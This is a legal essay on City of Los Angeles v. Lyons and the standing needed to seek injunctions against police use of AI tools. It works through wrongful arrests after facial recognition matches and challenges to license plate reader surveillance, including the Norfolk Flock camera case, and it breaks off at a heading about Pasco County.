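# City of Los Angeles v. Lyons and standing for injunctions against AI policing tools

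## What Lyons decided and why

In 1976, a Los Angeles police officer choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Lyons could sue for money but could not seek an injunction, which is a court order telling a defendant to do something or to stop doing it, because he had not shown that an officer was likely to choke him again. People who ask federal courts to restrict police use of facial recognition, license plate readers and other AI tools now face the same requirement to show that future harm is likely.

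At about 2 a.m. on October 6 of that year, two officers pulled over Lyons, a 24-year-old Black man, for a burned-out tail-light. By his account, which the city offered no evidence to dispute, the officers met him with drawn revolvers and told him to face the car, spread his legs and put his hands on his head. After the patdown he lowered his hands, and an officer slammed them back onto his head. Lyons complained that the keys he was holding hurt him, and within ten seconds the officer had a forearm against his throat. Lyons blacked out. When he regained consciousness, he was lying face down, spitting blood and dirt, with an injured larynx. The officers wrote him a traffic citation and let him go.

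Four months later he sued the city and four officers under Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue local officials and cities for violating constitutional rights. The statute allows both damages and injunctions. Lyons sought damages for his injury and an injunction barring the department's two neck holds (one presses on the windpipe, the other on the arteries at the sides of the neck) unless the person being held reasonably appeared to threaten immediate deadly force.

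The trial judge threw out the request for an injunction. After an appeals court revived the claim, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending. Higher courts put that order on hold, and it never took effect. In May 1982, with the case before the Supreme Court, the police chief banned the windpipe hold and the city's police commissioners suspended most uses of the other hold for six months. Lyons then said he no longer needed an injunction, but the city insisted the dispute was still live. The Court agreed, holding that a temporary moratorium did not make the case moot.

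### One lawsuit, two tests of standing

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. The Supreme Court derives the standing requirement from this limit. To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered or be threatened with an injury, the injury must be traceable to the challenged conduct, and a court ruling must be likely to remedy it. No one in *Lyons* disputed these requirements, but the justices disagreed about whether a plaintiff must meet them once for the whole lawsuit or separately for each remedy.

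The argument for assessing standing separately for each remedy rests on the third element, redressability. Young (2022) writes in the *Notre Dame Law Review* that the injury must be one that the requested relief can redress, so a judge has to look at what the plaintiff is asking for. Damages can compensate Lyons for the injury to his throat, but an order about future traffic stops cannot. Such an order is prospective relief, a remedy that governs future conduct, so it can only prevent future injuries. Under the Lyons rule, past injury alone therefore does not give standing for prospective relief, and the plaintiff must face a real and immediate threat of being injured again.

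Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, reasoned that Lyons would be harmed again only if the police stopped him and an officer choked him although he did not resist. White was willing to assume another stop in the reasonably near future, but he found the choking speculative. In a city the size of Los Angeles, some officers would no doubt use the hold illegally, but nothing suggested that Lyons would be their victim, and he alleged no further trouble with the police in the months before he sued. His fear of being choked again did not give him standing, because the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the threat was real and left emotional distress to the damages claim.

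White did name two showings that would have been enough, each in addition to a likely further encounter with the police:

- that all Los Angeles officers always choke any citizen they deal with, whether they are making an arrest, writing a citation or asking questions; or
- that the city ordered or authorized officers to act in that way.

White called these assertions "incredible", and he did not think Lyons had made either. The complaint alleged a city policy of using the holds where nobody threatened deadly force, and White read that as narrower than a policy of choking people who do nothing at all. The police manual reserved the holds for suspects who were violently resisting or trying to escape. An officer who followed the manual would therefore not choke a compliant motorist, so Lyons was in danger only if he resisted unlawfully or the officer broke the rules.

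White also gave a second ground for denying the injunction. Even if the damages claim gave Lyons standing to ask for one, courts grant injunctions only against irreparable injury, and White found no such threat because Lyons had not shown a real and immediate risk that police would choke him again.

### The two earlier cases

White argued that all this followed from precedent. In *O'Shea v. Littleton* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled against 19 residents of Cairo, Illinois, who accused a magistrate and a judge of setting bond without regard to the facts of each case, sentencing Black defendants more harshly and making people pay for jury trials. The Court held that past exposure to illegal conduct does not show a present controversy about an injunction unless continuing, present adverse effects accompany it. That exception matters a great deal to anyone whose injury is continuing.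 The Cairo residents would face these judges again only if they were charged with crimes, and the Court assumed that the residents would obey the law. It also objected to the remedy, which it described as "an ongoing federal audit of state criminal proceedings".

Two years later, in *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a federal judge's order that the Philadelphia police department overhaul its handling of civilian complaints. The judge had heard some 250 witnesses over 21 days. The Court counted about 20 constitutional violations in a city of three million people and 7,500 officers, and it saw no link between them and any policy of the mayor or the police commissioner. The plaintiffs feared what one of "a small, unnamed minority of policemen" might do. The Court had allowed injunctions against police in two older cases, *Hague v. CIO* and *Allee v. Medrano*, but it distinguished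 them because officials there had carried out a deliberate plan against labor organizers. An official plan therefore already mattered more than the number of incidents. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, objected that the argument from small numbers has no natural stopping point, because one could make it equally well about 500 incidents, or 3,000.

Neither precedent fully fitted Lyons, because he had a live claim for damages against the city. The Cairo residents had asked for no money from the judges, and the Philadelphia plaintiffs wanted only prospective relief. White reasoned in a footnote that the parties had agreed a court could hear the damages claim separately, so the Court had to judge the request for an injunction on its own, as in *O'Shea*. He then used the damages claim as a reason for denying the injunction, because a court could decide in that part of the case whether the choking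 was legal and compensate Lyons if it was not.

### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justices Brennan, Blackmun and Stevens, thought Lyons's damages claim should have settled the question of standing. A city owes damages under Section 1983 only when an official policy or custom caused the violation, so Lyons had to prove that Los Angeles's chokehold policy was unconstitutional whether he sought damages or an injunction. He therefore had every reason to argue the point hard, which Marshall believed was what standing was meant to ensure. In Marshall's view, the court should consider which remedy to grant only after deciding whether the city had broken the law. Federal procedure requires judges to grant a winning party all the relief it is entitled to, even relief it never requested. Marshall thought it perverse to demand standing for each remedy when a plaintiff need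 not list the remedies at all.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court dissent, Los Angeles officers applied chokeholds at least 975 times between February 1975 and July 1980, about fifteen times a month, and in more than three-quarters of the altercations they reported. Sixteen people had died after a chokehold since 1975. Twelve of them were Black men, in a city where Black men made up 9 percent of the population. Six of the sixteen died after the trial judge issued the injunction, which higher courts kept from taking effect.

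Marshall also attacked White's reading of the policy. A police training officer had testified that an officer may use the hold whenever he "feels" that an attack is coming, and a training bulletin referred to subduing any resistance. Instructors taught officers to keep squeezing until the suspect went limp. According to a pathologist, however, a person being choked struggles involuntarily, and nobody can tell that struggle from willful resistance. If that is right, the majority's distinction between people who resist and people who do not fails once the hold is applied, because the hold itself makes people struggle. The trial judge had also found that the officers used a department-authorized hold on Lyons without provocation, and the city did not contend that this finding was clearly erroneous.

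Marshall had the stronger evidence about the content of the policy, but it does not fully answer White's argument. White also held that, even under a policy as broad as Marshall described, Lyons had to show that he himself would probably be subjected to it again. Marshall replied mainly that no such showing should be necessary. If it were, he argued, no one could have the policy stopped, because no one can prove that he will be choked next, and the city could continue "as long as it is willing to pay damages". He wrote that a police force with a policy of shooting one suspect in ten would be equally safe from an injunction.

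The majority was concerned with who runs a police department. White wrote that federal judges should hesitate before issuing orders to state officers who enforce state criminal law. He listed other checks on the police, including damages, federal criminal prosecution of officers who deliberately violate rights, and state courts, which need not follow the federal rule on standing. He also mentioned local politics, since a heated public debate in the spring of 1982 had produced the moratorium. Marshall accepted that judges should stay out of the daily operation of a police force, but he did not think this injunction came close to that. It prohibited one technique in one set of circumstances, and its record-keeping requirement covered records the department already kept. He was right that it was far narrower than the Philadelphia order, though it also required an improved training program that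 the court had to approve. Congress later gave the executive branch part of the job of overseeing police. As Today in Civil Liberties History recounts in *Supreme Court Rejects Injunctions Against Police Misconduct*, a 1994 statute lets the Justice Department sue over a "pattern or practice" of abuse, and the department does not need a plaintiff who expects to be abused in the future.

### Whether courts are stricter when the defendant is the police

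Critics have attacked the rule for forty years. Brett (2026), a law professor who has litigated police misconduct suits, argues that courts apply *Lyons* inconsistently, enforcing it in police cases but finding ways around it in other fields. Brett gives two examples in *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, a comment on a 2025 Supreme Court order about immigration stops.

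In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court let Patrick Hamacher seek an injunction against the use of race in undergraduate admissions at the University of Michigan. The university had rejected him as a freshman applicant in 1997, and he had enrolled elsewhere. He never applied to transfer, and he had graduated by the time the Court ruled. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that the freshman policy would never affect him again. The majority relied on a trial-court finding that Hamacher intended to transfer once the university stopped using race. The Court defined the injury as unequal treatment in the competition for admission, not the loss of a place, so Hamacher only had to be "able and ready" to apply.

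Brett's other example is *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lorie Smith, a web designer who wanted to start making wedding websites and feared that Colorado's anti-discrimination law would force her to make them for same-sex couples. Colorado had not acted against her, but the Tenth Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court below, had already found that she had standing. The Cato Institute notes that every appellate judge who heard the case, including the dissenters, accepted this. Brett concedes that this lack of disagreement may have influenced the outcome.

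The legal test also differed. A person who plans to do something that a law arguably forbids, and who claims a constitutional right to do it, may sue before acting if there is a credible threat of enforcement. The law professor Richard Re argues in *Was There Standing in 303 Creative?* that Smith met this test under existing case law. She could expose herself to the Colorado law by opening for business. When Hamacher sued, he could at least choose to deal with the university again by applying to transfer, although the freshman policy he was challenging did not cover transfer students. Lyons had no comparable step to take. He claimed no right to commit traffic offenses, and whether he was choked depended on an officer's choice. Speakers do not always have standing, however. White relied on *Golden v. Zwickler* (1969), in which a man once convicted for handing out anonymous election leaflets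 lost because the congressman he opposed had become a judge and was unlikely to run again.

So *303 Creative* is weak support for Brett, and *Gratz* is better. The Court accepted Hamacher's stated intention as enough to establish a future encounter, though he had done nothing to bring it about, and it did not strictly require that the policy he challenged be the one he would face. Brett's broader point still holds in another form. If people who can trigger the injury themselves get standing easily, it will be hardest to get for those whose injury depends on a police officer's discretion, even when every judge applies the rule in good faith.

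Lower courts have found standing in some police cases and denied it in others, and Brett lists examples of both. In 1984 an appeals court denied standing to people who objected to police use of pepper spray in New Haven, because no official policy required its use. In 2016 a federal judge in New York denied standing to plaintiffs whom police had stopped at checkpoints, because they could not show that they were likely to be stopped again. Two years later another judge in the same district let plaintiffs proceed although each had been searched only once, because they alleged that such searches were routine.

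## Wrongful arrests after a face match: showing that it could happen again

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, on a warrant that accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. He had never visited Jacksonville Beach. The case began with a face match, a candidate identity that facial recognition software returns when it compares a photograph with a database. Prosecutors dropped the charge two months after the arrest. Dillon sued in June 2026, and like Lyons he wants damages and an order about what the police do in future. To get the order, he has to show a real and immediate threat that police will wrongly arrest him again.

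### From a photograph to an arrest

Dillon alleges each step in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and a New York firm filed for him in July.

The software turns the face in a police photograph into a numerical template, scores its similarity to the templates of stored photographs, and returns a list of the most similar faces. At most one person on the list can be the suspect, and if the suspect's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person. Florida's shared police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's license photographs, and a database that large is likely to contain someone who looks like the suspect.

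| Step | What happened, by Dillon's account | What would have to happen again |
|---|---|---|
| Image | An officer photographed a screen showing the restaurant's footage. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away. | A camera records a suspect who looks like Dillon. |
| Search | A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the image through facial recognition. | Police search a database that holds Dillon's photograph. |
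| Candidate | The sergeant reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. | The software returns Dillon, and an examiner passes on his name. |
| Officer's check | Dillon denied everything by phone and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager picked him out of six photographs. License plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles, had no record of his vehicles in the county. | An officer believes the match despite evidence against it. |
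| Warrant | The investigator left out the denial, the plate results and the 300 miles. A judge signed. | An officer omits such evidence again, and a judge signs again. |

Lyons's claim depended on two future events, another stop and an unprovoked choking. Dillon's depends on more, but a court should not treat them as independent, because once the first mistake happens, the later ones become much more probable. The photo lineup shows this most clearly. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the suspect, and police then surrounded his photograph with pictures of people who resembled him. Dillon was therefore likely to look more like the suspect than anyone else in the lineup, and the manager's choice mostly repeated the software's error. According to the ACLU lawyers, witnesses picked the wrong person from such lineups in more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests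 that followed a face match.

Dillon is also better placed than Lyons in one respect, because Dillon cannot stop resembling a stranger. On the Court's reasoning, Lyons could avoid a chokehold by not resisting, and the *O'Shea* plaintiffs could avoid coming before the judges by obeying the law.

The department's written policy is a bigger problem for Dillon. Jacksonville Beach tells its officers that facial recognition results are "strictly investigative leads" and that they may not act on the results alone. A court could read this as White read the Los Angeles police manual, and conclude that Dillon is in danger only if an officer breaks the rules. His lawyers reply that the policy requires officers to make their own identification without explaining how, so an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough. They also allege that the department didn't train officers adequately.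 If a court agrees with their reading of the policy, the arrest followed it, and Dillon comes close to making the second showing White named, official authorization. He would still have to show that the police are likely to single him out again.

### Would a risk of 1 in 300 be enough?

A hypothetical example illustrates how hard it is to show that a wrongful arrest could happen again to the same person. Suppose the police in a city of 600,000 people run 2,000 facial recognition searches a year, and 1% of them lead to the wrongful arrest of a resident. That makes 20 wrongful arrests a year, more than the 15 publicly known cases in the whole country. Yet the risk for any one resident is only 1 in 30,000 a year.

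Lyons was in a similar position, because chokeholds were common but any particular resident was unlikely to experience one. On Marshall's figures, Los Angeles officers applied about 180 chokeholds a year, including lawful ones, in a city of nearly three million people, or roughly one for every 16,500 residents.

Someone whom police have already arrested by mistake may be more likely than other residents to be wrongly arrested again, because their photograph stays in the database and the software has already matched it to a suspect's. If a camera films the real suspect at another crime, a new search could return the same innocent person. Suppose this raises the plaintiff's risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 300 a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one more wrongful arrest would be about 3%.

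The Court has never put a number on "real and immediate", but a 1 in 300 chance would probably fail. Marshall thought the majority's test would protect a policy of shooting one suspect in ten, which carries a far higher risk. Under White's test, standing depended on how likely the injury was, regardless of how serious it was. A plaintiff could still argue, with some force as policy, that a night in jail on a child-luring charge is so serious that a small risk should count.

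The example also overstates the risk by assuming that police arrest only their own city's residents. The people named in Dillon's complaint include a Georgia man wanted in Louisiana, a Tennessee woman wanted in North Dakota, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland and a North Carolina man wanted in Jacksonville. Because a search can match anyone in the database, the ordinary person's risk is even smaller than in the example. A plaintiff therefore gains little by proving that police keep searching his photograph, since they search millions of others at the same time. He differs from those others in his resemblance to a suspect, and he needs evidence that this resemblance will lead to another match.

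The Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, lost her job after her arrest and still worries five years later that she might come to police attention again, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Her fear is reasonable, but under *Lyons* fear alone does not give her standing.

### Dillon's evidence of future harm

Dillon asks for compensatory damages from all the defendants, punitive damages from the investigator and the sergeant, and a declaration that his arrest and prosecution lacked probable cause (the reasonable grounds for suspicion that the Fourth Amendment requires). He also wants the court to order Jacksonville Beach and the Jacksonville sheriff to adopt written policies and training to prevent future violations. Only this last request directly raises the *Lyons* problem. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*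 describes its purpose as helping to prevent wrongful arrests of "other people". That is a good reason for the policy, but *Lyons* requires a plaintiff who seeks an injunction to be protecting himself from future harm.

His lawyers allege that he is personally at risk because his photographs remain in the system that misidentified him, he cannot remove them, and every search of the system includes them. They add that a deputy in Lee County, where he lives, used facial recognition to identify him as a suspect in a bar altercation in April 2023. This additional match strengthens the evidence of risk, but the lawyers do not allege that it was wrong, and Lee County is not a defendant.

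That creates a problem with the remedy, because at least 196 agencies could search the statewide database in 2022 and an order against two of them would not bind the rest. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) records that Dillon originally sued the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office as well. That office runs the database, so it was the defendant best placed to deal with his photograph, but the amended complaint leaves it out.

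Dillon's best evidence is the arrest of another man, Jalil Richardson. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Richardson for an auto theft in March 2026, more than a year after prosecutors had dropped Dillon's case. Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, 400 miles away. According to the lawyers, the office described him as an "85% match", showed the victim a photo lineup and did nothing else to check. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The arrest suggests that the office had learned nothing from Dillon's case. It would help prove a custom for which the sheriff must pay damages, but it is weaker evidence that the office will wrongly arrest Dillon again.

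As of early December 2026, no court appears to have directly applied *Lyons* to an arrest after a face match. The rulings so far concern damages.

### Why damages claims avoid the problem

A federal judge in Kentucky issued the most important of these rulings in November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on a face match.

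In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. The warrant did not protect the detective from the suit at this stage, because Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

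Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, had also claimed qualified immunity, which protects individual officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith rejected the defense for now. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so Kilmer can raise the defense again once there is evidence. Qualified immunity does not block injunctions, and cities cannot claim it. A person suing over a face match therefore faces qualified immunity when seeking money from the officer and *Lyons* when seeking an order about future arrests.

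Osorio does not have to satisfy *Lyons* to recover damages, because his injury has already happened. Winning damages for that past injury would not show that he has standing for an injunction, and it might weaken his request for one. Florence's policy already treats matches only as leads, which helps Osorio show that the detective acted badly, but it would also let the city argue that it neither ordered nor authorized what happened.

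Damages claims can still fail on the merits. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for 10 hours. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. A witness had picked Woodruff from a photo lineup. The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* summarizes its supporting brief, which argued that a lineup built on a bad match does not supply probable cause either. *Osorio* leaves that question open, because Meredith was ruling on an allegation that the detective had only the match. Lineups are common in these cases, so the open question may matter more than the one he decided.

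Jason Killinger's lawsuit in Reno shows what it takes to hold a city liable as well as the officer. Police arrested him after the Peppermill casino's facial recognition system produced a match. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes January 2026 testimony in which the arresting officer accepted full responsibility and agreed that a match needs corroboration, which he did not have. Killinger's lawyers have since added the city as a defendant. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works on wrongful convictions, began supporting his lawsuit in September (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). A city can be liable for its policy or custom, which can include a deliberate failure to train, and Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*,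 describes training as the deciding issue.

The reported dispute is about liability for the past arrest. If Killinger sought an injunction, he could at least name a place where he might be wrongly matched again. The casino's cameras could flag him on his next visit if its system still holds the photograph that caused the error. Like Hamacher in *Gratz*, he could bring about the encounter himself, by returning. He would then have to show that a Reno officer would again arrest him without checking, and the first officer's admission makes that harder to predict.

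### What Detroit agreed to

Robert Williams got rules for future cases without a contested injunction. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 over a shoplifting he had not committed, after a false match and a photo lineup, and held him for about thirty hours. He asked for an injunction as well as damages, as noted in Biometric Update's *ACLU seeks to make facial recognition use by police a civil rights*. In June 2024 the city settled. It agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and accepted these terms, most of which appear in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*:

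- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match alone. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- Examiners must tell detectives, courts and attorneys what made a search less reliable, a duty described in the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*.
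- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of color.
- An audit must cover every case since February 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second term addresses the weakness that *Osorio* leaves open. Before imposing it over Detroit's objection, a judge would have had to find that Williams was likely to be wrongfully arrested again, that the city had broken the law, and that the order was no broader than the violation required. A settlement requires none of these findings. Because the damages claim gave the court a live dispute, the two sides could agree on rules that protect people other than Williams.

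Consent also addresses White's worry about federal judges running police departments. In the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), Detroit admits no liability and promises to enforce a facial recognition directive that its Board of Police Commissioners had approved a month earlier, so the judge did not have to write a policy for the city.

This route works only if the city agrees. Damages, legal fees and bad publicity give it reasons to do so, but a city that expects to win on *Lyons* can pay for the past arrest and refuse to change its rules. Detroit's promise also has a time limit, because the court kept power to enforce the agreement for only four years from June 28, 2024 (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). Unless the parties extend that period, anyone who wants a federal judge to hold Detroit to these rules after June 2028 will need a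 new lawsuit and their own proof of likely future harm.

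## Cameras and predictive lists: harm that is still going on

Police in Norfolk, Virginia, run 176 license plate readers. Over four and a half months in early 2025, those cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car about 475 times and Crystal Arrington's about 325 times. The two drivers had sued under Section 1983 for an injunction against the system. They did not need to show that a past injury was likely to happen again, because the cameras were still photographing their cars. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that they had standing to challenge the photographs, but ruled for the city on whether it had broken the law.

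### A camera that photographs everyone

Norfolk's cameras stand on poles beside the road. Each one photographs nearly every vehicle that passes in one direction, day and night, and uploads the images to a database. Software from the supplier, Flock Safety, reads the plate and records the car's make, color and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. The police generally keep the images for 21 days. The cameras read each plaintiff's full plate two or three times a day on average, so at any moment the database holds roughly 40 to 60 photographs of that plaintiff's car.

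White had found it incredible that Los Angeles officers would choke everyone they dealt with. Norfolk installed its cameras to photograph every passing car, and they do so without an officer choosing which cars to record or anyone breaking a rule. The plaintiffs will almost certainly be photographed again the next time they drive across town. They also fit the exception in *O'Shea* for continuing injuries.

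Norfolk replied that taking pictures on a public street cannot invade anyone's privacy, so the drivers had no injury. Judge Mark Davis rejected this as an argument about the merits. When a court considers standing, it assumes that the plaintiffs are right about the law and asks whether the conduct they object to is affecting them. Davis relied on *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA* (2017), in which the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, held that intercepting and copying someone's internet communications is an injury whether or not anyone reads them.

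### Why the drivers could not challenge searches of the database

The photographs matter mainly because police can later search the stored database for a particular plate, vehicle or person. Davis treated these searches, called queries, separately from the photographs, following a 2025 ruling about Illinois.

After a shooting on a suburban Chicago expressway, Illinois installed about 300 license plate readers on expressways in Cook County, as Moore (2024) recounts in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*. Two residents sued over the cameras and the police's use of a national plate database. Judge Martha Pacold held that they had standing to challenge the cameras, which would keep photographing their plates, but not the database searches, because they had not alleged a substantial risk that police would soon look them up.

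The facts were even clearer in Norfolk, where both sides agreed that the city's police had never queried a plate registered to either plaintiff, except as part of the lawsuit. They also agreed that the plaintiffs were law-abiding and did not expect a query in future. A query depends on an officer's decision, as the chokehold did, so at this stage the drivers faced the same difficulty as Lyons.

The Supreme Court had applied similar reasoning to secret surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to people the government might target challenged a statute that let it intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. By five votes to four, the Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' injury depended on guesses that the government would target their contacts, use this statute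 to do it, get a court's approval, succeed in the interception and pick up the plaintiffs' side of the conversation. They had no evidence that any of this had happened to them. The Court also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they could not show was coming.

*Clapper* fits license plate queries well, and it is harsh because people rarely learn that police have looked them up. The majority responded to the secrecy problem by pointing out that the government must notify people before using intercepted material against them in court. That requirement helps defendants, but not a driver whom police looked up and never charged. Two years later, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, an appeals court let plaintiffs challenge the bulk collection of telephone records. By then a leaked court order had shown that the government was collecting the records of millions of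 customers, so the plaintiffs could prove that theirs were among them.

Tyler Murkerson alleges that Coweta County deputies looked up his car in the Flock camera system for months while he was suing the sheriff over an earlier arrest (Torpey, 2026, *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*). He wants to represent other people whose vehicles Georgia police looked up without recording an investigative reason. Past queries alone would not give him standing for an injunction. But if his allegations are right, months of queries, with a motive that may persist, are much better evidence of future queries than a single one would be.

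The Norfolk plaintiffs may also have conceded more than they had to. Officers can search the system without a plate number, by describing a vehicle or by pulling up every photograph one camera took during a chosen period. The parties agreed that nobody had queried the plaintiffs' plates. But the cameras had photographed their cars hundreds of times, largely at busy intersections, so the cars could easily have appeared in a search for somebody else. It is uncertain whether that would count as an injury, but it would be a more realistic basis for standing than a prediction that police will one day investigate them.

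### Stored images in Baltimore

The Fourth Circuit's leading case on mass surveillance, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, does not fit neatly into this division between photographs and queries. Baltimore police had hired a contractor to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared as blurred dots, and the contractor kept the images on its servers for 45 days. A group of activists sued. By the time the full appeals court ruled in 2021, the city had ended the flights but still held some of the images.

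The court, closely divided, held that the plaintiffs could still seek an order barring police from accessing the remaining data. It also held that they were likely to win, because looking at the data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. An earlier three-judge panel had unanimously found that people in the photographs had standing, although the plaintiffs did not claim that police had identified them.

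So Baltimore residents could challenge access to a database, while Norfolk drivers could not. Davis noted that the Baltimore ruling concerned access, but he did not explain the difference. The reason may be that anyone who opens an aerial image sees everybody in it, while a query for one plate returns one car. A search of everything a camera recorded in a given hour is much closer to the Baltimore case.

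Oddly, the division also lets drivers like those in Norfolk ask a judge for the drastic remedy of stopping the city from photographing everyone, but not for the milder one of requiring officers to get a warrant before they search.

### Standing did not bring victory

Norfolk tried to use the plaintiffs' partial loss on standing to win the rest of the case. The city argued that if the plaintiffs could not challenge queries, the court should not consider what a query would reveal, and that photographs nobody looks at reveal nothing about a person's movements. Davis said the city would surely win on that approach but did not decide whether it was correct. Pacold had seen the same obstacle in Illinois. If the appeals courts adopt the argument, standing to challenge the cameras will help drivers very little, since they object to the photographs because police can search them.

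Davis then asked what the Norfolk database could reveal if police searched it. He compared it with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police had invaded a man's privacy by obtaining 127 days of his cell phone's location history without a warrant. That history averaged 101 locations a day, which Davis put at 30 to 50 times as many as the plate readers captured. Norfolk's cameras stood in 75 clusters across 66 square miles, and when they photographed a plaintiff's car more than once in a day, the photographs were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart. The plaintiffs were among the 5% of drivers the cameras captured most often. Davis concluded that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today".

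Some evidence favored the plaintiffs. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents them, quotes Norfolk's police chief in *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026) as having said it would be "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance" without passing a camera. The plaintiffs' experts also showed that the data could help reconstruct a driver's likely route. Davis thought modeling a probable route was very different from recording the actual one, and he was right about the evidence before him. But a record of someone's weekly visits to a clinic can be just as revealing even if the cameras miss everything in between.

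The Illinois drivers lost for similar reasons. NPR Illinois' *Lawsuit challenging Illinois State Police use of license plate readers dismissed* (2025) reports that Pacold relied on plates already being visible to everyone, but left open a different answer if the technology advances. Her final judgment dismissed the claims against the cameras with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot refile them, but it dismissed the database claims without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could bring those again if they found evidence of a query.

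A test that depends on how much the cameras capture is hard for police to apply. In a lecture summarized in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr argues that a rule based on the number of cameras would give police a reason to stay just below the limit. He sees two coherent choices: using plate readers on public roads is always a search, or it never is.

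### New rulings, and two appeals

In early October 2026, Judge Sara Hill became the first judge in the country to hold that a search of Flock's database violated the Fourth Amendment, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). A deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had looked up a car in the database knowing only that it had a California plate. The search returned a month of location data, including more than 50 sightings in several states (Sanders, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, 2026). Hill barred prosecutors from using the evidence that resulted from the search.

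Norfolk's cameras collected about as many photographs of each plaintiff's car in three weeks. Hill and Davis therefore disagreed about something more basic than the amount of data, although the Oklahoma sightings covered a much larger area. Hill was also ruling in a criminal case, where the defendant knew about the query and did not need standing for an injunction. Her reasoning concerns the part of the system that Schmidt and Arrington could not challenge.

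Most courts have ruled the other way. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) held in March that using a plate reader was not a search, and a federal judge in Alabama declined to follow Hill in November. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases point toward Hill's view. The strongest support for that view may be *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling that the Constitution protects people's Google location histories. Davis and Pacold both ruled before *Chatrie*. The appeals courts will have to decide whether it extends to fixed cameras, which record a car only when it passes.

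The Illinois appeal is further along. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, heard argument in late September 2026, and its judges seemed skeptical of reviving the suit, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit*. In the Norfolk appeal, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a supporting brief in April, which the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) describes. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

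While the appeal was pending, it came out that Norfolk officers had logged "protestor identification" as a reason for searching, according to Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), which summarizes a local newspaper report. Since July 2025, Virginia law has limited searches mainly to criminal investigations, missing people and certain alerts. Under White's reasoning, a city can answer such evidence by blaming officers who broke the rules. Still, a driver who regularly attends protests could use the evidence to show a greater risk of a query than Schmidt and Arrington did.

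### Pasco County's list

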